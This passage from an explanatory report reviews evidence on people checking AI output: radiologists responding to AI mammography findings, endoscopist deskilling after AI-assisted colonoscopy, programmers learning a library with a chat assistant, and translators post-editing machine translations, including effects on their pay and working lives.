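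The doubled odds, which look like the opposite of automation bias, may partly reflect the kinds of mistakes the AI made. Second readers rejected 63% of its false alarms about large calcium deposits, which are usually easy to recognize as harmless, but only 21% of those about benign masses. If the radiologists' own false alarms were harder to recognize, second readers would correct fewer of them even if they were equally suspicious of the AI and the radiologists. In an experiment Sánchez cites, identical wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from AI or from a human expert.

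The preparation also differed from that in Dratsch's experiment. In Strasbourg, readers practised on ten cases and received a summary of the software's accuracy and common mistakes, whereas Dratsch's readers began with ten correct suggestions. Every second reader in Strasbourg saw a first opinion, so the study can show that AI's mistakes were less persuasive than colleagues', but not that AI's mistakes were harmless. Second readers left 233 of the 446 wrong first opinions uncorrected.

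Although second readers were better at correcting the AI's mistakes, final decisions were less accurate when the AI read first (80.8% compared with 85.0%). On its own, the AI found about as many cancers as the radiologists (83.6% compared with 84.3%), but it raised false alarms in 28.5% of healthy cases, compared with 15.5% for the radiologists. The researchers had set the AI's threshold so that it would find about the same share of cancers as the radiologists, but they had not required its false alarm rate to match. Second readers rejected many of the extra false alarms, but not enough to make up the difference.

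The second readers also rejected 13 correct findings by the AI, but none by colleagues. The final decisions caught 85.2% of cancers when the AI read first, compared with 90.7% when a radiologist did. If the second readers had accepted those 13 findings, the AI-first figure would have been roughly 92%. Their suspicion of the AI thus helped with false alarms, but it also led them to dismiss enough cancers to explain the whole difference between the two rates.

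### From test sets to screening

Radiologists read images differently in a test than at work, even without AI. In the *Reader bias* study, the original radiologists had caught 61% of the cancers during ordinary screening and cleared 98% of the healthy women. When other radiologists read the same images in a set where half the women had cancer, they caught 81% and cleared only 67%. With AI, they caught 75% and cleared 86%, which was closer to the results from ordinary screening. In Strasbourg, even after adjustment for how rare cancer is in screening, readers would have recalled 168 of every 1,000 women with a radiologist reading first and 208 with AI first, compared with 32 in the Norwegian programme. Readers in these tests have many more doubtful suspicions that AI could lead them to drop than they would have at work.

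AI makes far fewer mistakes in screening, but radiologists could respond to each one just as badly. Suppose 8 of every 1,000 women have cancer and the AI misses 2 of them. If the radiologist's chance of finding each of those 2 fell from 71% to 39%, as in the eye-tracking study, screening would miss about 0.6 more cancers per 1,000 women. In the MASAI trial, screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women overall, but that increase could still include a loss of this size if AI helped radiologists find enough other cancers.

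The German data from Eisemann and colleagues allow a rough check. Their software classified examinations as normal in both groups, but in the control group neither radiologist was using it. Radiologists there found 25 cancers among the 107,164 examinations that the software classified as normal, or one in about 4,300. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among such examinations, or one in about 7,700. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36.

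This 45% drop matches the relative drop in the eye-tracking study, but the match is probably partly luck. The numbers are small enough that chance could nearly explain the difference, and the AI group contained more of the easier images. The radiologists sent about 5% of these examinations to a consensus discussion in both groups, so they did not simply pass them without scrutiny. If the 16 missing cancers are real, they are a downside of an arrangement in which accepted alerts led to 204 diagnoses.

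Live screening provides better evidence that radiologists dismiss correct AI findings. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports on the consensus discussions in the Stockholm study. When only one radiologist had flagged an examination, 14.2% of cases led to a recall, and 3.4% of the recalled women had cancer. When only the AI had flagged it, 4.6% led to a recall, and 22% of those women had cancer. That is about 5 cancers detected per 1,000 examinations flagged by a single radiologist and 10 per 1,000 flagged by the AI. The radiologists were therefore much stricter with the AI's findings, even though those findings led to more detected cancers.

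The radiologists' scepticism is understandable. In Warren and colleagues' study, arbitrators rejected 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false recalls and 93 correct ones, so about 25 of their rejections were right for every one that was wrong. After the study, 15 of the 21 readers who answered a survey said they "somewhat trusted" the software, and 12 complained that it flagged too many calcium deposits.

Radiologists get much less practice at noticing the AI's misses than at rejecting its false marks. They can see a false mark and reject it, but a cancer that both they and the software missed may surface only months or years later. *The message matters* notes that people also tend to overlook rare targets. An update to the software or the mammography machine could make misses more common without anyone noticing. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser therefore recommends that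 each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of images representative of its own patients.

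## Do people lose the skill they need to check AI? Evidence from endoscopists and programmers

Reviewers have usually learned what a correct result looks like by doing the work themselves. If AI takes over part of the work, they get less practice and may eventually catch fewer errors. An employer could not detect this decline just by tracking how much AI output reviewers approve.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill that people already have but no longer practise unaided. Newcomers may never acquire the skill, which Marchi and Corbetta (2026) call "upskilling inhibition" in *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*. Researchers have to test the same people before and after they start using AI to detect deskilling, and compare people who learned with and without AI to detect a failure to learn. An expert who is out of practice may recover quickly, while someone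 who never learned the skill needs to be taught it.

### A drop in detection in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, which are growths on its lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer if they aren't removed. AI software can mark suspected polyps on the live video. The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

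*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced AI software in late 2021. Once introduced, the software was on for some days and off for others as part of a randomized trial. The 19 endoscopists had an average of about 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before the introduction and 22.4% (145 of 648) after it. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

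The endoscopists had little time to lose their skills. Excluding an initial familiarization period, the study counted 734 colonoscopies with AI, or about 39 per endoscopist, and they still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without it. A skill built over decades is unlikely to fade that quickly. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. If AI did cause the drop, reduced motivation and focus seem a more likely explanation than lost skill.

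Something other than AI may also have caused the decline, as Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). In January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. These extra patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues note that the later group included more men, who have adenomas more often. But the group was also slightly younger, and the researchers did not know the reason for the colonoscopy for more than a third of patients in both periods, so they could not fully adjust for it. They also had no data on how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether the endoscopists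 had started to hurry.

With AI, the detection rate in the Polish centres was only 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% the endoscopists had managed without it a few months earlier. In an earlier trial, the same software raised detection by about 20%, which would have taken the original 28.4% to about 34%. A change in patients would explain the low rate easily, because it would lower detection both with and without AI. Deskilling could explain it only if it was strong enough to cancel out the software's help. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that randomized trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI, because using it made endoscopists worse at the unaided colonoscopies in the comparison group.

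The drop was also very uneven. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. The women did about a quarter of the later colonoscopies but account for about two-thirds of the overall drop. At the two centres with the highest initial rates, detection fell from 34.6% to 24.6% combined, and at the other two it fell from 22.3% to 19.7%. Unusually high rates tend to fall back by chance, which may explain why the drop was so uneven but not why the average fell, since unusually low rates should have risen in the same way.

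Sánchez seems right to classify the Polish result as a "signal", meaning a finding that rests on a single study or on a design open to other explanations.

### No lasting change in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Six had done more than 1,000 before the study, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers calculated the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that doesn't require laboratory tests.

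| | Poland | Norway, experienced | Norway, less experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| What they had to find | Adenoma or cancer | Polyp of 5 mm or more | Polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Without AI, before | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, later | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) | 27.2% (AI removed) | 36.3% (AI removed) |

Detection without AI did not change significantly from the first phase to the last in either Norwegian group. AI clearly helped the less experienced endoscopists while they had it, but there is no clear sign that they learned anything lasting from it.

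### Why the results differ

Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the difference. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. The experienced Norwegians performed their last-phase colonoscopies on average about four months after those with AI, so a dip in detection that lasted only a few weeks would barely show.

The two studies also measured different things. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the endoscopists seem to have missed mostly less dangerous growths. The Norwegian study did not count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so if endoscopists started to miss adenomas that small, only the Polish rate would fall.

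The experienced Norwegian endoscopists may not have relied on the AI much, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. Some endoscopists in the study disliked its sound alerts. People who pay little attention to the AI are unlikely to lose skills because of it.

If more exposure to AI does more harm, the amount of exposure doesn't explain the difference. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists each did about 180 colonoscopies with AI, more than four times the number counted in Poland.

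The two studies' results are also closer than they look, because both are compatible with a moderate drop in detection. After the AI was removed, the experienced Norwegians' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower than before, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. At the low end of that interval, their detection rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%. In Poland, the odds were 31% lower, with an interval from 11% to 47% lower.

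The unchanged detection rate among the less experienced Norwegians is not entirely reassuring, because their last phase came on average 17 months after their first and they should have improved with practice. Polyps should also have been more common in the last phase, since patients were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, but the comparison between the two phases does not adjust for these differences. AI may have slowed these endoscopists' learning, but only a comparison group of similar endoscopists who never used it could show this. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

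A study from Japan also found no deskilling. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists at one centre for three years and found no decline in detection without AI. Those who already found adenomas in at least 25% of patients improved. Pedersen and colleagues caution that endoscopists may get better or worse over such a long period for reasons unrelated to AI. The Japanese team included developers of the AI software.

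The Norwegian and Japanese results make a large, lasting loss of skill unlikely among experienced endoscopists, at least over the first few years. They don't rule out a temporary dip when the AI is off.

### Learning colonoscopy with AI

The best evidence on newly trained endoscopists suggests that AI can help them learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI to three who had trained without it. Each had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. In their first 1,000 colonoscopies without AI after training, the AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the other group in 30.3%.

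With 6,000 patients, chance differences between patients are unlikely to explain this gap. But each group had only three endoscopists, who were not randomly assigned, so one unusually careful person could account for much of it. The AI-trained endoscopists also spent longer inspecting the bowel (a median of 9 minutes compared with 8), although 38% of the inspection times were missing. Orzeszko and colleagues think these endoscopists had learned from the frequent alerts to look more closely.

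This is plausible because the trainees still did most of the work. They had to steer the camera, search the bowel and judge each mark the software made, and the marks immediately showed them what they had overlooked. An AI that writes code can do the whole task, so a learner may get much less practice.

### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with a randomized experiment connected with the AI company Anthropic. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Everyone could use instructions and web search, and half also had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write complete solutions if asked. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors in it.

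The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.01). Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, although it is about 15% of the available points. The AI group was not significantly faster. The score gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the ones closest to a reviewer's job, though the researchers had not planned this breakdown in advance. Programmers without AI ran into more errors while working (a median of three, compared with one) and had to solve them on their own. They learned more even though four of the 26 did not finish the second task in time.

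Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
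| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The programmers who left the checking to the AI scored lowest, but the groups were tiny and the programmers chose their own approach. Someone who cares about understanding Trio would probably ask more questions and learn more, with or without AI.

The experiment measured learning over about an hour. Shen and Tamkin told the programmers to work as fast as possible and paid them a flat fee, so the programmers had less reason to learn Trio than they would in a job that required it. But newer AI agents can do more of a programming task without help, and Shen and Tamkin expect this to worsen the loss of learning.

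*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) reports a similar result from a newer experiment, in which 55 computer science students did three C programming tasks with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group wrote better code (89% compared with 69%) but remembered less, scoring 41% on an immediate recall test, compared with 53% for the web search group. Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%. The gap hardly grew, so the ChatGPT group seems to have learned less rather than forgotten faster. Some of the questions were about details of the students' submitted code, and people naturally remember less about code they didn't write. In an earlier study of Python beginners that Bergh and Vassar cite, AI also improved coding performance but had no significant effect on retention, either immediately or a week later.

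None of these experiments tested whether people who learned with AI can later find mistakes in its work, which is what matters most for reviewers. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which reviews this research, notes that no existing study can substitute for such a delayed test. Shen and Tamkin came close by asking quiz questions about finding errors, but they asked them immediately after the task.

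### Does unaided practice help?

An obvious remedy is to have people do some of the work without AI. When Marchi and Corbetta surveyed 118 lung specialists in ten countries, 84% wanted training sessions without AI, and 70% supported formal rules such as a minimum number of procedures without it. AI is still uncommon in the specialty, so these are opinions about a possible future problem, and the survey did not measure anyone's skill.

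The Polish study accidentally tested this remedy. After AI was introduced, the endoscopists still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, far more than any minimum is likely to require. If AI lowered their detection, alternating between days with and without it was not enough to prevent the drop. But the drop may have had another cause, in which case the study is no evidence that they needed a remedy.

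Supporters of unaided practice often point to airline pilots, who also supervise automation and may have to take over from it. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Only two said they at least sometimes kept their skills sharp by switching off both the autopilot and the flight director, which tells pilots how to steer. Even so, the pilots' ability to read the instruments and control the plane by hand was mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display and noticing failed instruments after the researchers had secretly disabled the warnings.

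Reviewing AI output is much more like noticing a failed instrument than like steering a plane. Practising the manual part of a job may therefore preserve a skill that would have lasted anyway and do little for the one reviewers need. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots' mental skills depend on how actively they follow what the automation is doing. Pilots' performance on the mental tasks was related to how often their minds wandered from the flight while the automation was on.

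The simulator study can't show that the pilots' skills had declined, because the researchers had not tested them earlier or compared them with pilots who flew without automation. Better evidence of decline comes from a 1971 study, described by Casner and colleagues, in which newly trained pilots stopped flying for four months. Their mental skills deteriorated significantly, while their control of the plane held up well. But because these pilots had stopped flying, the result may not apply to pilots who supervise an autopilot every week.

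There is little direct evidence that practice helps working pilots. Casner and colleagues found no significant link between recent practice and how well pilots flew by hand during arrival and approach. They could not test for a link in navigation because none of the 16 pilots practised the older method used in the study.

Marchi and Corbetta write that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires a minimum number of manual flying hours to counteract the effects of automation. The guidance in the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) is weaker. Airlines must train pilots in manual flight, but the document, which has no legal force, only recommends that airlines identify suitable opportunities for it on ordinary flights.

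If a hospital required less experienced endoscopists to practise without AI, some patients would also leave with polyps that the software would have helped to find. In Norway, the less experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in about 8 more of every 100 patients when they used AI. Simulators avoid this problem, but Marchi and Corbetta do not cite any test of whether simulator training prevents deskilling from AI.

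Getting people to work without AI can also be hard. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, about a quarter to a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even though those in the second study were explicitly warned not to.

Some experimental evidence supports changing how AI helps learners. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes an experiment in high-school mathematics in which unrestricted AI improved students' practice results but lowered their later results without it. A tutoring version that gave more structured support largely avoided this harm. In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. They may have been weaker at puzzles to begin with, so this is not good evidence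 that raising the cost of help would improve learning.

The remedies for experienced workers are still proposals. Budzyń and colleagues suggest "cognitive forcing", which means making people think before they accept a suggestion, and software that explains its output. They also call for randomized crossover trials, in which the same endoscopists would work under different conditions in random order. Such trials could vary the share of colonoscopies done without AI to find out how much unaided work, if any, is enough to maintain detection.

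## Translators who correct machine translations

Translators were correcting machine output years before chatbots appeared. Agencies, which pass clients' work to freelancers, began sending out machine translations for correction on a larger scale around 2016, when Google switched to neural machine translation. In this method, a neural network learns from existing translations. Chatbots such as ChatGPT have since become another source of drafts. Translation therefore has a longer record than most occupations of what happens to work and pay when people move from producing text to checking it.

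### How post-editing works

A post-editor usually works with two columns, the original text and the machine translation, both divided into segments of about a sentence. For each segment, the post-editor reads both versions, checks that they mean the same thing, and corrects any errors in the translation. The post-editor must also keep names and technical terms consistent throughout the text.

Clients can ask for light or full post-editing. In light post-editing, the translator corrects only errors that change or obscure the meaning and leaves clumsy phrasing alone, which may be enough for an internal document. Full post-editing should produce a text as good as a human translation. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026) told post-editors to make research summaries acceptable for a French-language journal, which is close to full post-editing. Light post-editing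 saves time on polishing, but the translator still has to compare every sentence with the original.

A common rule of thumb for translating from scratch is 2,000 to 3,000 words a day. Agencies expect post-editors to work much faster, so they pay them less per word. The discount roughly reflects the expected gain in speed, so an agency that halves the rate is in effect asking someone who used to translate 2,500 words a day to post-edit 5,000 for the same pay.

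### A fluent sentence with the wrong meaning

One of the texts in an experiment by Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (*QE4PE*, 2025) was a medical summary with the sentence "No significant differences were found with respect to principal diagnoses". The researchers deleted the word for "no" from the machine translation, so that it reported significant differences.

The altered sentence is grammatical and would not stand out in a medical paper. To find the error, a post-editor has to compare the translation with the English and notice that one short word is missing from an otherwise accurate sentence. Ten of the 24 professional translators in the experiment corrected it.

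When a machine translation is clumsy, readers can at least tell that something is wrong. *On the correctness of machine translation* describes an experiment in which people edited machine translations from English into Finnish without seeing the English. They worked out the correct meaning of about half the sentences, and the results suggest that they could use context to repair wrong word forms and muddled relations between words. But if the system leaves out a "no", the editor may see nothing to repair. Neural systems learn to produce likely wording, so their mistakes also tend to look like something a person might have written.

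### How much time AI saves

The largest experiment covered here on translators' speed is a randomized trial in Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024). Merali recruited 300 professional translators through the freelance platforms Freelancer and Fiverr to translate short business, academic and literary texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Most had help from one of 13 language models, while a control group had no AI. Three experienced translators graded each translation from 1 to 7, and a grade of at least 6 earned a $2 bonus.

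A text took 414 seconds on average with AI, 31% less than the 601 seconds it took without. The average grade rose from 4.51 to 4.71, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). When Merali accounted for differences between languages and tasks, the gain was 0.24 points with a standard error of 0.10, which would normally count as significant. AI seems to have saved time without lowering quality, and it may have raised quality a little.

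The comparison with the control group is less solid than you might expect from a trial with 300 participants, because only 108 of the 1,500 tasks in Merali's analysis, or about 22 translators' work, were done without AI. The trial's main purpose was to compare the models with each other. For every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, translators took 12.3% less time and their grades rose by 0.25 points.

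Larger models helped slow translators more than fast ones. Translators who had taken longer than the median on a first text without AI saved 21.1% of their time for each tenfold increase in computing power, compared with 4.9% for the faster half. Merali calls the two groups low-skilled and high-skilled, but the slower translators may have been more careful rather than less skilled. If AI narrows the gap in speed, fast translators will find it harder to charge for theirs.

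The trial is more than two years old, and the models it used are much less capable than current ones. Merali later ran a similar experiment with consultants and analysts.

More recent work shows that the time saved depends on the text. Sarti's team tested whether post-editors work faster when software highlights likely errors. Twenty-four translators corrected biomedical summaries and social media posts in Italian or Dutch, with no highlights or one of three kinds. No kind made them consistently faster. Two-thirds of the translators who had highlights were slower with them on biomedical texts, some taking twice as long, but the same proportion were faster on social media posts. The researchers suspect that highlights in medical texts prompted slow terminology checks, while those in social media posts often marked style problems that were quick to fix.

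### The errors post-editors leave in

Sarti and colleagues planted 13 serious errors in the machine translations, including a deleted "no". The six translators without highlights corrected 44% of them. Those with highlights corrected 60% to 63%, depending on the kind of highlight.

| Planted error | Corrected by translators without highlights (of 6) |
|---|---|
| Added text | 6 |
| Verb with the opposite meaning | 4 |
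| Wrong medical term | 4 |
| Deleted "no" | 3 |
| Two numbers swapped | 1 |
| Three wrong acronyms in one text | 0 for each |

With so few translators, the results for single errors are rough. Still, wrong acronyms seem especially easy to miss, perhaps because nothing in the surrounding sentence conflicts with them. Only one translator corrected the two swapped numbers, but four corrected a wrong number in another text. Highlights didn't help with the deleted "no". Software can only highlight the words around a missing word. Two of the three kinds of highlights marked this error in both languages, but only 5 of the 12 translators who worked with those two kinds corrected it.

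Because some errors had been planted, the researchers also had other translators annotate ordinary errors in 148 segments. Across the two languages, the machine translations contained 94 major errors and 190 minor ones. After post-editing without highlights, an average of 43 major and 156 minor errors remained. Post-editors reduced major errors by about half and minor ones by less than a fifth. These are net reductions, since editors can also introduce new errors.

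The translation model was modest even for its time, and the researchers chose texts that were hard for it to translate. Today's systems would probably make fewer errors. The results are more useful as evidence that professionals miss many errors than as an estimate of how many errors remain in a typical post-edited text.

Knowing the subject may matter as much as knowing how to translate. Minder and colleagues asked experts in language technology and a group of translators and linguists to correct French machine translations of research summaries in that field. The experts left 68 machine errors unchanged, while the other group left 131. The experts' versions averaged 196 words, compared with 177 for the other group's and 175 for the original machine translations, which suggests the experts rewrote more freely.

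This comparison favours the experts. The researchers encouraged the experts to edit summaries of their own publications, so they already knew what each sentence should say. The other group had only four members, some of whom may have been students or professors rather than working translators. A translator who specialized in language technology might have done as well as the experts, but the experiment did not test this.

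Post-editors also change text that the machine translated correctly. In a pilot study of five students working from English into Finnish, Koponen and Salmi found that most edits were correct but 34% were unnecessary. Unnecessary edits seldom harm the reader, but they take time, and a post-editor who is paid by the word earns nothing extra for them.

### How a discount per word makes people hurry

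Translators' hourly pay is the rate per word multiplied by the number of words they finish in an hour. If an agency cuts the rate by 30%, a translator has to spend 30% less time on each word to earn the same per hour.

Suppose a translator charges $0.10 a word and translates 2,500 words from scratch in an eight-hour day, earning $250. The table shows the effect of different cuts to that rate. The last column assumes that AI saves 31% of the translator's time, as it did in Merali's trial, so the translator can produce about 3,600 words a day.

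| Cut in the rate | Words a day needed to earn $250 | Time for a 20-word sentence at that pace | Earnings from 3,600 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,778 | 207 seconds | $324 |
| 30% | 3,571 | 161 seconds | $252 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 115 seconds | $180 |
| 70% | 8,333 | 69 seconds | $108 |

If the per-word rate falls by 30%, nearly all the benefit goes to the client, who pays less, while the translator handles more words for about the same daily income. After a 50% cut, the translator either loses more than a quarter of that income or has to save another 45 seconds on every sentence.

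The easiest way to save those seconds is to read the translation and check the original only when something seems odd. That is enough to find clumsy phrasing, but not a deleted "no". A lower rate can therefore lead to more of the errors that clients are least able to notice, even if every translator intends to be thorough.

None of the experiments here varied the rate, so this effect is still an inference. Sarti and colleagues found no clear relationship between how fast translators worked and how much they improved the text, but they compared naturally fast and slow translators, not the same translators with and without pressure to hurry.

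Actual discounts vary widely. In the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, Petr Čermoch, who translates TV subtitles from English into Czech, describes how one large subtitling agency cut the rate it offered from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. This is the 70% cut in the table. Another translator, who works on legal, financial and academic texts, reported cuts of about 50% per word.

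A survey by the translation company GTS Translation suggests smaller pay cuts. About half of the translators who responded gave no discount for post-editing, arguing that it can take as long as ordinary translation. Most of the others charged 10% to 30% less, although some charged as little as half price. But only 212 of the 3,300 translators contacted replied, according to tcworld's *The state of machine translation post editing*. The survey also covers what translators say they charge, whereas the Financial Times reports what agencies offered, and translators who refuse a 50% cut may lose the work.

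### Control, satisfaction and pay

The best evidence on post-editors' working lives comes from a survey of members of the UK's Institute of Translation and Interpreting in August and September 2024. *Translators' Work-Related Quality of Life* (Sakamoto, Van Laar and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 381 translators, all at least partly freelance. On average, post-editing made up 23.5% of their translation work. A third did none, and 18% did it more than half the time.

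The translators rated most aspects of their working lives above 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. Their overall quality of working life averaged 3.58, compared with 3.43 in an earlier survey of UK academics, but they scored much lower than the academics on control at work (2.91 compared with 3.45). About half disagreed that they were paid fairly given their experience, and just over a quarter agreed (the average was 2.64).

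Translators who did more post-editing reported less control, lower wellbeing and a lower overall quality of working life. They were less likely to feel that their work used their skills or that their pay was fair, and they had worse relationships with agencies and clients. But they enjoyed post-editing more and found machine translation more useful. Average enjoyment of post-editing was still low, at 2.36.

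Translators can enjoy post-editing and still be dissatisfied with the job. Those who like it probably accept more of it, and practice may make it less annoying, but neither enjoyment nor practice gives them a say over the rate or the deadline.

The survey can't show that post-editing caused the dissatisfaction. Translators who work directly for clients, without an agency, were less willing to post-edit, and they also felt more in control and more fairly paid. Some of the difference attributed to post-editing may therefore come from working for agencies. The report doesn't give the strength of these relationships or say whether they remain after adjusting for the share of direct clients.

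Of the UK translators, 66% intended to stay in the profession for at least five years, and willingness to do post-editing made no significant difference. Of the 212 who answered an open question about their working lives, 78 mentioned not having enough work and 30 were considering a change of career.

For *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (2026), Bowker and Rodrigues surveyed members of Quebec's professional association for translators in November and December 2025. More respondents agreed than disagreed that their work had shifted from translation to post-editing. Of the 197 who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI, 29.4% were thinking about it, 52.8% were not, and 17.8% were undecided. On AI in general, 44% of respondents had mixed feelings, more than a quarter felt positive, and just over a fifth felt negative.

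Bowker and Rodrigues call the Quebec result starker than the British one, but the two surveys used different questions. Someone thinking of leaving may still expect to be translating in five years. The Quebec survey also came more than a year later, and only 175 of the association's roughly 2,750 members completed it. Translators with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to spend the estimated 45 minutes it required.

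### Expertise at the price of correction

Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, argues that freelancers are losing pay and skill as clients use AI for the first draft and hire people to correct it. Clients assume almost anyone can make these corrections, so they no longer pay extra for expertise. Freelancers learn mainly through paid work, and correcting machine errors leaves them less time to practice writing or translating. As AI improves, there is less to correct, and those who specialized in correction have lost their old skills without gaining new ones.

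The argument about pay is well supported in translation. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese, told the Financial Times that checking a machine translation thoroughly is "two or three times harder than pure translation work", for half the pay. The newspaper reports that many experienced translators refuse this work, called post-editing, and that less skilled and less experienced people replace them. More companies are also starting to use machine translations without human correction, and Rajpal expects the same to happen to correction work in general.

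The argument about skill is more speculative. Rajpal's paper is a position paper, and its own evidence comes from interviews that are still in progress. The studies of endoscopists and programmers suggest that someone who learned a skill before AI arrived may keep it better than a newcomer can acquire it. None of the translation studies here tested how well people translated unaided before and after they took up post-editing.

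Post-editors may be underpaid because clients can't see their most valuable corrections, so the low price of correction doesn't prove that it needs little skill. A client who can't read the original has no easy way to tell a carefully checked translation from a skimmed one, because both are fluent. Clients who can't see the difference have little reason to pay for it, and careful translators will lose work to cheaper ones. Rajpal also cites research in which people paid less for AI-assisted work even when its quality was the same.

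A more optimistic view is that AI lets translators produce more and concentrate on difficult work. In Merali's trial, translators earned 16.1% more per minute for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train their model. But Merali paid a fixed amount per task plus a bonus for quality, so the translators kept the whole benefit of working faster. Freelancers keep it only if clients don't cut their rates. Those with their own clients can better resist cuts than those who depend on agencies.

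Specialists may also have more bargaining power. GTS Translation reports that legal and medical translators were better able to resist pressure on prices. Results from Minder's team suggest that subject knowledge helps people find errors, so clients have a good reason to pay for it. But if subject knowledge matters more than training in translation, a client could also ask a bilingual lawyer or doctor to correct the translation. In Quebec, specialization was among the most common strategies for staying in the profession, although the translators there most often described themselves as generalists.

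Mao and Zheng (2025), in *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators' Roles and Identities?*, interviewed 41 translators and surveyed 268 who used generative AI. They found that heavy reliance on AI harmed translators' professional identity, especially when they used it for tasks that require expertise. To protect that identity, they recommend stronger cross-cultural skills and a better understanding of AI. These translators had chosen to use AI, most of them to be more productive by their own account. Someone who decides when to consult a chatbot has much more control than someone who is given a machine translation to correct by a deadline. The study also excluded 84 people who did not use AI, so it provides little evidence about translators who avoid it or have left the profession.

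Labour-market figures support the pessimistic view for translators as a group. According to the Financial Times, translators' share of all US employment is almost 20% below its peak, and their typical wages are now consistently below the average for the whole economy. Those figures cover only employees, but new translation projects on large online marketplaces for freelancers also fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's release. Post-editing can't explain all of this, because translators' relative pay in the US began to fall around 2010, years before neural machine translation, and because some clients stopped hiring anyone. Any gains specialists have made from AI have not been large enough to raise the average.

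Trainee translators used to learn on straightforward texts, which clients now increasingly give to AI. Bowker and Rodrigues asked translators whether AI had changed their willingness to supervise students on work placements. Of the 48 to whom this applied, 23 were less willing or no longer willing, and 7 were more willing. Quebec's professional association requires a work placement as part of the degrees that lead to certification, so a shortage of supervisors would also limit how many new translators can learn to judge machine translations.

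## Software companies: more code than reviewers can read

Programmers checked each other's work, a process they call code review, long before AI wrote any of their code. A programmer who has finished a change usually opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change to a shared body of code. One or more colleagues read the changed lines and leave comments, and the author revises the change or explains it. Once the reviewers approve it, someone merges it into the shared code. AI now writes much of the code that programmers review, and they receive far more code to review than they did before.

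### What code review is for

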